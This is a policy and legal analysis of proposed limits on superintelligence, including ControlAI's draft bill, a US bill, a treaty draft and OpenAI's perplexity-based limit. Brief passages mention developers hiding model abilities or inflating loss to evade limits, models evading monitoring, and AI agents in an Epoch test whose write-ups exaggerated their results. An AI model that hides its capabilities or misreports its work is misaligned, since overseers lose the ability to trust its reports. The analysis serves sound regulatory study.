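Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Anthropic has since promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). At a rate of 14 points a year, a 14-day delay would hold back about half a point and a 90-day delay about 3.5 points, even if all progress stopped during the wait.

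Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. Slowing to 50 would not avert the danger, and he thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

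The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At 14 points a year, AI would gain 21 points in that time, enough to rise from 160 to above the line in the example.

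### "Material improvement" in the British draft

ControlAI's draft bill relies partly on the size of each improvement. Under clause 13, an improvement in a dangerous precursor skill, such as hacking, is "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity". Activities designed to produce a material improvement count as facilitating the development of a superintelligence, and an actual material improvement triggers the bill's presumption of a substantial risk.

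The clause does not specify what to compare a system with. Suppose experts consider a gain on a hacking test material only if it is at least five percentage points, and a company releases twenty updates that each add two points. If the experts compare each update with the one before, none counts as a material improvement, even though the score has risen by 40 points in total.

The offence refers to "activities", in the plural, so prosecutors could reasonably treat all twenty updates as one programme and show that the company designed it to produce the full 40 points. This would be harder if twenty companies had each made one small improvement to a freely available model. Each could say that its work added only two points, although the draft's presumption also covers activities "materially connected with" a material improvement.

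Clause 13 can also treat weak systems more strictly than strong ones. An expert would probably call a rise from 2% to 12% on the hacking test meaningful, even though the system still fails most of the time. A rise from 96% to 98% halves the number of networks that can keep the system out, but the expert might not call it meaningful because it looks small.

The Home Secretary could prescribe tests and thresholds, but these would be evidence of a material improvement, "not conclusive evidence". A developer below the threshold could still face prosecution, and one above it could still dispute the result. A court could therefore disregard a bad test, but developers would have less notice of what is illegal.

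The draft's emergency powers depend on how advanced a skill is, not on how much it has improved. Under clause 29, the Home Secretary can order a developer to stop an activity if a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to British security. This power applies even if the developer has broken no law, so it would cover a system that became dangerous through twenty small updates. But someone has to notice the danger before the Home Secretary can act on it, and an order lasts at most six months unless the Home Secretary renews it.

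A drafter could close most of the loophole for small improvements by measuring every improvement from a fixed reference, such as the best system on the day the law took effect, and by adding together all later changes, whoever made them. A developer would then need to know how far its starting model had already advanced beyond that reference, which a public register could record.

### OpenAI's moving limit

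OpenAI's proposal would stop developers at a limit and later let them pass it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would base the limit on perplexity and other measurements. Developers could cross it only once their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Unlike a ban, the proposal would therefore allow superintelligence in stages.

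Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities average about −1.15. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of about 3.16, which means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens. If a better model raised the last probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the perplexity would fall to about 2.24. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

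OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the pretraining loss and would be 1.15 in the example. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Stanciuc points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that Pachocki has not proposed a number for the first limit. If loss keeps falling at the rate Cotra and Denain found for most of 2026, OpenAI's models will go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. At the earlier rate, this would take almost three years.

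Perplexity can't show how far an AI has surpassed people in general, because models surpassed people at predicting text years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a model far below human level at most other intellectual work. A limit "relative to people" would therefore need other tests as well.

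### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but argued that basing a limit on perplexity has three drawbacks, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Because loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining strength changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but a regulator tracking only perplexity would have found little improvement even after adding up every step.

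Developers could also make a capable model's loss look worse, and Kaplan thinks they would give up almost nothing by doing so. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate model does not always have the lower perplexity. For example, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5 has a perplexity of 2.5, although its first choice is never right. Another model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.00001 the other time. Its first choice is right 90% of the time, but its perplexity is about 3.5.

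Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models each have a total loss of 8 on the same sentence, the one that splits it into 10 tokens averages 0.8 per token and the one that splits it into 12 averages 0.67. A regulator could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead and testing every model on the same text, but OpenAI's published figures come from its own private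 code.

A fixed perplexity limit would still slow progress, but it wouldn't hold capability at a fixed level. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov analysed 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with the same perplexity after pretraining, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. Ivanov concludes that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' models. It might not, because companies under a limit would put more effort into improvements the limit didn't cover.

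Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking overall ability would deal with most of the problem, provided developers can't hide their models' abilities during tests.

### Calculating a margin

A fixed threshold needs a margin, a gap between the highest permitted capability and the prohibited level. Without one, a developer could pass a test just below the threshold and cross it a week later.

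Let T be the prohibited level and S the score at the latest test. The system's true ability might be higher than S by a measurement error, e. If capability grows by g points a year and the next test is t years away, the developer could add g × t points in the meantime. After that, better tools and further training might add another u points. To keep the total below T, the regulator needs S + e + gt + u < T, so:

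Margin = gt + e + u

Epoch AI's trend gives g = 14. The upper end of Gemini 3 Pro's interval is 4.4 points above its score, so e = 4.4. Ivanov's 6.9 points is a rough estimate of what a year of better methods can add to a model without improving its pretraining, so it can be used for u. The table uses these figures with a prohibited level of 180.

| Time between tests | Growth | Error | Later gains | Margin | Highest permitted score |
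|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 12.5 | 167.5 |
| Six months | 7.0 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 18.3 | 161.7 |
| One year | 14.0 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 25.3 | 154.7 |

More frequent testing narrows the margin, but even continuous testing would leave 11.3 points. If growth doubled to 28 points a year, six-monthly tests would require a margin of 25.3 points, the same as yearly tests at the current rate. A legal cap on the growth rate would help because the regulator could use the cap instead of a growth forecast. With a cap of five points a year and tests every six months, the margin would be 13.8 points.

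The allowance for later gains depends on who controls the model. If it runs only on the developer's computers, a regulator can test it again when better tools appear and order the developer to withdraw it. For a model with published weights, the margin has to cover years of improvements. At 6.9 points a year, three years of gains alone would require a margin of 20.7 points.

### What a wide margin costs

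In the example, Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 is 17.5 points below the prohibited level, yet the model would be illegal if tests took place every six months. It would be legal if they were monthly. With yearly tests, the highest permitted score would be roughly that of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025.

If AI progresses at 14 points a year, a margin of 18.3 points gives up about 16 months of progress that would not have crossed the line. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a 16-month delay could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. Under a permanent ban the loss would be larger, because nobody could ever use the systems inside the margin, however harmless they were.

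Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up some benefits, but think the alternative is worse because it risks human extinction. People would keep the AI they already have, and much of its value may come from uses they haven't found yet. Someone who thinks the danger is real but much smaller could reasonably want a narrower margin.

Better measurement would allow a smaller margin, and so more progress, without adding to the risk. If more thorough tests halved the error, the highest permitted score would rise by 2.2 points, or about eight weeks of progress. A drafter could also apply the margin only to abilities such as hacking and manipulation, and leave developers free to improve a model's knowledge of medicine. This would work only as far as developers can improve harmless skills without also improving dangerous ones. Clause 13 of ControlAI's draft addresses this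 difficulty by requiring precautions against improvements that carry over from one to the other.

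## Which research and precursor abilities a ban would cover

Clause 13 of ControlAI's draft is part of a scheme for controlling precursors, which are the resources, abilities and lines of research that lead towards superintelligence. The draft divides precursors into three kinds, and the rules get stricter from one kind to the next.

| Precursor | What the draft lists | Rule | Penalty for breaking it |
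|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, meaning hardware built mainly to run AI | Monitored: suppliers record who uses it | Civil penalty |
| Skills | Cyber attack, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Restricted: developers must take precautions against improving them | Fine |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Banned | Up to life imprisonment |

The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers of AI hardware. They would have to record who uses it, how much and, as far as they know, for what. Any supplier, designated or not, would also have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the ban, much as British banks have to report suspected money laundering.

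The rule on skills is harsher than the table suggests. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding the four skills during training, or they could be fined. But a company that set out to build a materially better hacking agent would also count as facilitating the development of a superintelligence, and would risk the heaviest penalties in the draft.

Some of the skills are defined very broadly. Under the draft, an AI can acquire money if it can independently obtain enough to pay for "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". The draft sets no minimum amount, so an agent that sells birthday cards online and pays £5 a month for its website would qualify. High-risk technology includes nuclear and biological weapons, but also vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", so an AI that designs delivery vans could be covered too.

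### A method, a subject or an ability

Scher and colleagues would restrict research, whether people or machines do it, if it advances towards superintelligence or would make their agreement harder to verify. A way to train one large model across thousands of home computers would be an obvious example of the second kind, because inspectors look for large clusters of chips. The restrictions would start with certain kinds of machine-learning research and could expand later. Inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and listening to whistleblowers, since they can't detect a new idea by monitoring electricity use.

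According to Reason, the American bill restricts systems with any of six precursor characteristics, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking. Roll Call also lists helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. If the statutory wording on deception is as broad as that description, the bill would restrict a program that bluffs at poker.

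Suppose a scientist working alone with pen and paper discovers how to train AI ten times as efficiently. The draft by Scher and colleagues would probably restrict this work. Clause 6 of ControlAI's draft would not apply because no AI did the research, and the American rule on traits would not apply because there is no AI system for it to cover. If an AI made the same discovery unsupervised, all three drafts could apply.

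Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The existing bill uses that term once and does not define it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reserves it for fully automated AI research that needs no human intervention. Under that definition, a company could comply with a ban by keeping one person in the process. A broader definition, such as any AI that helps build a better AI, would ban how every leading laboratory now works.

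### How much of the research AI already does

AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Walsh (2026), in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*, reports that it wrote 80% of Claude's codebase. That share shows little about who directs the work, because an engineer may have decided what every function should do before the AI wrote it.

A better measure is how much work AI does without close supervision. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

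*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's twofold acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, other causes account for 0.2 of the increase, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2).

That estimate is very uncertain. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and the question of what to research rarely has one.

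Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent something by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Agents tried to match a training method from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The method has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human researchers' method and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups exaggerated what they had found.

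The two results are compatible because METR studied a company where people and AI work together, while Epoch AI studied AI working alone. AI can greatly speed up the coding and the experiments while people still supply most of the good ideas. AISI similarly reports that AI currently proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects, but people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

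Under the American bill, a developer could cite Epoch AI's result to argue that its model cannot "automate" research. Prosecutors would answer that the model only has to "greatly accelerate" research, and that a 1.7-fold speedup meets that standard. They could also quote Sanders and Casar's September press release, which said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The press release is not part of the statute, but Reason has good grounds for concluding that the bill would outlaw models already in use.

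### Clause 6 applied to a laboratory

ControlAI's ban on automated research does not depend on what a model can do. An accelerant is an "objective", so a company can commit the offence while its agents are still failing. To convict, a prosecutor would have to establish five things:

1. The Home Secretary has made regulations that list automated AI research as an accelerant, as the draft requires.
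2. The work is AI research and development.
3. The accused is trying to enable AI systems to do it "to a substantial extent".
4. Those systems act with "material autonomy".
5. The accused engaged in the work intentionally.

Most of this is easy to establish for a leading laboratory. The draft's examples of AI research include designing, implementing, training and testing AI systems, so writing the code for a training run counts. The draft doesn't set a number for "substantial", but most judges would consider 80% of a codebase substantial, and they might say the same of 26% of all research work. Intention is also fairly clear, because leading companies announce that they are building automated researchers.

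The outcome therefore depends on material autonomy, which has two conditions. The AI must determine or materially influence the "objectives, agenda, designs or methods" of the research, and a person must not have specified or approved these before "each material stage". The table applies both conditions to four ways of working.

| How the laboratory works | Does the AI influence the research? | Does a person approve in advance? | Material autonomy? |
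|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer specifies an algorithm and the AI writes the code | Very little | Yes | No |
| The AI proposes ten experiments and a scientist chooses two before any run | Yes | Yes | No |
| An engineer asks for faster training, and the AI tries 40 changes overnight | Yes | Only the goal | Probably |
| The AI picks a research question and returns a week later with results | Yes | No | Yes |

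Ordinary AI-assisted programming would not be an offence, even if AI wrote every line. Using an AI's ideas would not be an offence either, provided a person approved each one before the AI acted on it. Letting an agent find its own methods overnight probably would be an offence, although this is now ordinary work too, and much of the 26% at Anthropic presumably resembles it. If Anthropic did that work in Britain, its engineers could face life imprisonment for doing what their employer expects.

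The draft does not define a "material stage", so they could plausibly argue that the whole night's work is one stage. On that reading, the engineer approved the stage's objective at the start and will review the changes before the next stage, when the company uses them in a real training run. The prosecution could reply, also plausibly, that the agent chose 40 methods and nobody approved any of them.

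Clause 6 also has a loophole. It requires only that a person has approved the work, and the test for nominal human involvement in clause 5 applies only to precursor skills. A company could hire staff to approve everything unread, and its research would be legal although nobody understood it. A drafter could fix this by repeating the test in clause 6.

Whether clause 6 should cover so much current work is harder to settle. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Someone who wants to ban only dangerous work would conclude that clause 6 applies too early. ControlAI can reply that a precursor rule has to apply early, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right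 now*, Cotra (2026) notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's own threshold suggests a definition based on how fast AI is progressing instead of how closely people supervise it. But the rate of progress describes a whole company, and an engineer can't tell from a day's work whether the company is moving 1.8 or 2.1 times as fast as it used to, though they do know whether anyone approved last night's experiments. Supervision is therefore the better test for a criminal offence, while the rate of progress is better for deciding when a regulator should inspect a company.

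Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks which configurations of AI research need stronger safeguards. A drafter could use the same approach to narrow clause 6. An agent that speeds up a fixed training program would need less supervision than one that can rewrite its successor's goals, start a large training run and decide whether the result is safe to use.

### Papers, safety work, chips and defence

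Theoretical research with a modest aim can turn out to matter a great deal. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, mainly as a better way to translate languages. Clause 6 would not have covered the paper because people wrote it. A ban on improving AI algorithms would have, but a regulator reading the paper that year would have had little reason to expect that most leading models would soon depend on the transformer. A rule on theoretical papers would therefore have to restrict many harmless ones to stop a few important ones.

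ControlAI's draft does not exempt safety research. Its list of AI research includes testing systems and designing "evaluation methods", so a team that let agents invent their own tests for deception could commit an offence. The ban binds the Crown, so this applies to AISI as well. Researchers who study how models deceive people need a model that can do so, and the American bill would forbid them to possess one.

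An exemption for anything called safety research would be easy to abuse. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, taught AI systems to perform tasks by asking people which of two attempts they preferred. Companies later used the technique to turn language models into helpful chatbots. This safety research also accelerated AI, because it made the models much more useful and attracted a great deal of investment. A licence for a named team, model and set of experiments would be safer than an exemption based on purpose, because the regulator could check whether the team had kept to its plan.

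The draft treats **chip design** as AI research if the chips are mainly for AI. Engineers could still design a faster chip themselves. They could also use software to arrange the components, as Google has done for its AI chips, if they approved the layout before the next stage. The word "primarily" would exempt a chip made mainly for video games, even if AI companies bought half of them. Scher and colleagues judge a chip by whether it would undermine their agreement. A design that let a small, cheap machine do the work of a large cluster might undermine it, whoever invented the design.

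Defensive security is the most awkward case, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. ControlAI defines the cyber skill as gaining "unauthorised" access. A security company works with its customers' permission, but an AI that can break into one bank with permission can usually break into another without it. The company would therefore be deliberately improving a precursor skill, and the draft does not accept a beneficial purpose as a defence.

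A drafter could allow tools that find and repair flaws in source code but do not exploit them. This would help, although a repair often shows an attacker where the flaw was. A drafter could also let licensed companies run attack tools on monitored computers, as governments license laboratories to handle dangerous viruses. Neither option would remove the risk that somebody steals the tools, but a complete ban would leave British companies to face foreign attackers without such tools.

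### Publishing ideas and building machines

Research restrictions also limit what people may write and publish. In March 1979, a US federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author, Howard Morland, had used unclassified sources. The judge reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, while wrongly forbidding it would restrict the magazine's freedom. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could make the same argument. But the government abandoned the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

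Computer code raised a further difficulty, because it both explains an idea and makes a machine do something. In the 1990s American export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program online. A federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) that his source code was expression and the licensing system was unconstitutional censorship. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment, which guarantees freedom of speech, protects source code.

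Courts can bar people from publishing code even when the code is protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for removing copy protection from DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at the ideas in it. The same reasoning would apply more strongly to a model's weights, because nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers, whereas programmers do learn from reading each other's source code.

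The usual reply to the free-expression objection is that a ban regulates conduct. A chemist may discuss nerve agents in a journal but may not make ten tonnes of one. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage and Ice Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court held that conduct does not become legal merely because people use words to carry it out. Training a model, which takes warehouses full of machinery, is conduct, and so is setting agents to work on its successor. This reply is convincing for clause 14, which bans automated research, and for most of the American bill.

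The legal case is weaker for the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose, because those restrictions could apply to a theorist who only thinks and writes. To stop such a person from publishing, the United States would have to justify censorship in advance, which the Supreme Court almost never allows. Signing a treaty would not change this, since under the leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) a treaty cannot free the government from constitutional limits. The government could more easily withhold public money from the research, or make secrecy a condition of employment for scientists who work on it.

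British law allows more restriction. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but permits limits that are necessary and proportionate for purposes such as national security. ControlAI's draft mentions Article 10 once, in its definition of manipulation, which excludes an AI that persuades people only to express an opinion. The draft gives no equivalent protection to a researcher who publishes a paper. The Export Control Act 2002 offers a model for such a protection, since it forbids ministers to use export controls to restrict the communication of information in the ordinary course of scientific research, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it has to.

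## Proving intent to build superintelligence

One company might set out to build a superintelligence, and another might build one by accident while trying to make a better office assistant. The danger is the same, but the law usually treats the two differently, because a serious crime normally requires proof of what the accused intended or knew.

### Five states of mind

The usual American terms for a defendant's mental state come from the Model Penal Code, published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The code ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Some laws impose strict liability, which requires none of these. In the table, a company's AI office assistant has turned out to be a superintelligence.

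| Mental element | What the prosecutor must prove | Evidence that might prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The accused wanted to build a superintelligence | A memo: "We want an AI that no government could stop" |
| Knowledge | The accused was practically certain that the assistant would be one | "We only want an assistant, but it will certainly be able to defeat the army" |
| Recklessness | The accused knew of a substantial risk and took it without justification | "There's a one in ten chance that it could defeat the army. Train it anyway" |
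| Negligence | The accused should have known of the risk | No memo, but any competent laboratory would have checked |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the accused's state of mind | The assistant itself |

English law largely merges purpose and knowledge. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may find that people intended a result they did not want if they knew it was virtually certain.

A ban that required proof of purpose would not cover a company that wanted only revenue and regarded superintelligence as a likely side effect. Strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, would give developers the strongest reason to stay far below the prohibited level. But nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities, so people who had taken every reasonable precaution could also go to prison.

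Judges resist strict liability for serious crimes. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. The House of Lords quashed her conviction, because courts assume that Parliament requires a guilty mind unless an Act clearly provides otherwise. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a man knew his rifle could fire automatically. The summary by Sanders and Casar mentions no mental element, but American courts would therefore probably read one into it. According to *Reason*, the bill they later introduced covers reckless as well as intentional violations.

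### Intentional development

Clause 7(1) of ControlAI's draft creates two versions of the development offence. A person commits the first by intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligence, and the second by recklessly disregarding the risk of doing so.

The intentional version does not specify whose design matters. Read literally, the clause makes an engineer guilty for intentionally writing code for a project whose real purpose only the directors know. A court would probably follow *Sweet v Parsley* and require proof that the engineer at least knew the purpose, but a drafter could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

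Prosecutors would often not need to prove that anyone wanted to build a superintelligence, because under clause 7(2) intent to materially improve a precursor skill is enough. If a company advertises that its new hacking agent can break into twice as many networks as the old one, the advertisement is good evidence of that intent, even if nobody at the company has ever thought about superintelligence.

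Clause 7(3) rules out three excuses for intentional development:

- The accused meant the work to produce benefits.
- The accused followed voluntary safety rules.
- The work was an adjunct to research for other purposes.

Criminal law does not normally accept a good motive as a defense. Someone who kills a dying relative out of pity has still committed murder. But a developer accused of intending to build superintelligence can deny that intent, for example by showing that they were trying to build something else.

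The exclusion of voluntary safety rules matters most to the leading companies, which rely on policies such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* to show that they are acting responsibly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. That makes some sense for a legal product that might go wrong, but if the product itself is illegal, a published plan for building it carefully is closer to an admission of intent.

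### A coding assistant under clause 8

Under Clause 8, reckless disregard requires a substantial risk that the work could develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. The accused must also have failed to give that risk "due consideration", or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

Two presumptions make this much easier to prove. Suppose a company retrains its coding assistant, whose score on a hacking test rises from 30% to 45%. Nobody wanted the rise. An inspector then finds that the company forgot to filter one set of training data, as the Home Secretary's regulations required. The prosecution could argue as follows:

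1. The rise is a material improvement in a precursor skill.
2. The court must therefore presume that there was a substantial risk.
3. The company broke the regulations at the time of the alleged offence, and the breach is materially connected with the risk. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, this is enough to establish that the company disregarded the risk.
4. The company is guilty of reckless development. The managers responsible could face life imprisonment.

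The prosecutor does not have to show that the assistant was close to superintelligence. Even if an expert estimated a one-in-a-million chance that this update would lead to superintelligence, the court would still presume that the risk was substantial.

It is unclear whether the company could use the expert's estimate to rebut the presumption. The rule about breaching regulations applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". The rule about material improvements has no such words, so a prosecutor could argue that Parliament meant it to be absolute.

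The draft is also inconsistent about excuses. Breaching the regulations is a separate offence, punishable by a fine, but only if the company had no reasonable excuse. Clause 8 has no such exception. If the filtering software had failed because of an unforeseeable fault, the company would be innocent of the minor offence but might still have to defend itself against the major one, though it could offer the fault as contrary evidence.

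A company that obeyed the regulations could still be reckless. The court must consider how foreseeable the risk was, whether the accused ignored warnings or test results, and what additional precautions they took. But it must disregard precautions meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. For example, removing more hacking material from the training data would count in the company's favour, but an emergency shutdown plan would not.

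### Recklessness or negligence?

ControlAI's "reckless disregard" is closer to negligence than to recklessness as English criminal law usually defines it. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to some newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out, but it caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because a person is reckless only if aware of the risk. Under clause 8, someone who never noticed the risk can be guilty, since failing to give it due consideration is enough.

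ControlAI's clause is fairer than the English rule that *R v G* abolished, which ignored the accused's age and understanding. Under the clause, a court would compare the accused with a reasonable person who has the same expertise, so it would expect more of a chief scientist than of a trainee.

There is a good argument for covering people who were unaware of the risk. If guilt depended on awareness, a company that avoided testing its models would be safer from prosecution than one that tested them and found a problem. American courts partly solve this by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. But under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the accused must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, so a laboratory that was merely careless would escape conviction.

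English law allows life imprisonment for gross negligence only when somebody has died and, under *R v Adomako* (1994), the jury considers the conduct bad enough to be criminal. Clause 8 requires neither a death nor unusually bad conduct. A drafter could borrow the test for dangerous driving, which is driving "far below" the standard of a competent and careful driver. That would protect a company that forgot to filter one data set, but not one that never considered the risk.

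The court would also have to decide what a reasonable AI company does. If every leading laboratory lets agents experiment overnight, the defence will argue that the practice is reasonable. An American appeals court rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a civil case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution.

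### Presumptions and the presumption of innocence

In England, the prosecution must normally prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. How far a presumption changes this depends on what the accused has to do in reply. If the accused only has to produce some evidence, the prosecution must disprove it. If the accused has to prove the point on the balance of probabilities, a jury that cannot decide whether the point is true must convict.

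The rule about breaching regulations seems to require only some evidence. Clause 22, which makes people liable for helping with someone else's offence, looks stricter. To use its defence, individuals must "show" that they did not intend to take part in prohibited work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer whose employer had lied about a project would therefore lose the defence if the engineer had not asked enough questions.

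In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights allowed presumptions against the accused within reasonable limits, which depend partly on what is at stake. British judges consider the penalty, among other things, when they apply this test. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), where the maximum sentence was three months, they accepted that a man found drunk in charge of a car had to prove that he was unlikely to drive it. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught with cocaine faced a possible life sentence, and most of the judges thought he should only have to produce some evidence that he had not known what was in his bag. ControlAI's maximum sentence is also life, so a court would probably interpret clause 22 in the same way.

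Scher and colleagues go further in Article II of their draft agreement, under which any AI development that exceeds the agreement's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence. A hospital that trained a diagnostic model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fall under this rule unless the agreement's technical body had approved the project. The rule might also cover a university that used 2 × 10²² FLOP, about two weeks of computing on 16 H100s at full speed, and forgot to report it.

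This rule is sensible between governments. American inspectors can measure a Chinese training run but cannot cross-examine China's leaders about the run's purpose, and waiting for proof could be disastrous. A wrongly accused government could use the treaty's dispute process, although it might face sanctions in the meantime.

An American criminal court could not use the same rule. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court reversed the murder conviction because jurors might have thought that the accused had to disprove intent, or that he was not allowed to. Even a weaker presumption needs a basis in fact. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Court struck down a statutory presumption that anyone with marijuana knew it was illegally imported, because it could not be confident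 that most users knew where their marijuana came from.

A presumption that large training runs are aimed at superintelligence would have the same weakness, because many of the models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 were ordinary commercial products. A legislature that adopted the treaty could avoid this problem by making unauthorised training itself a crime, so that prosecutors would not have to prove or presume its purpose.

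### When everyone sells superintelligence

For offences that do depend on intent, a company's use of the word "superintelligence" became less useful as evidence in September 2026, when President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call). In that usage, the word covers any AI, including a spam filter.

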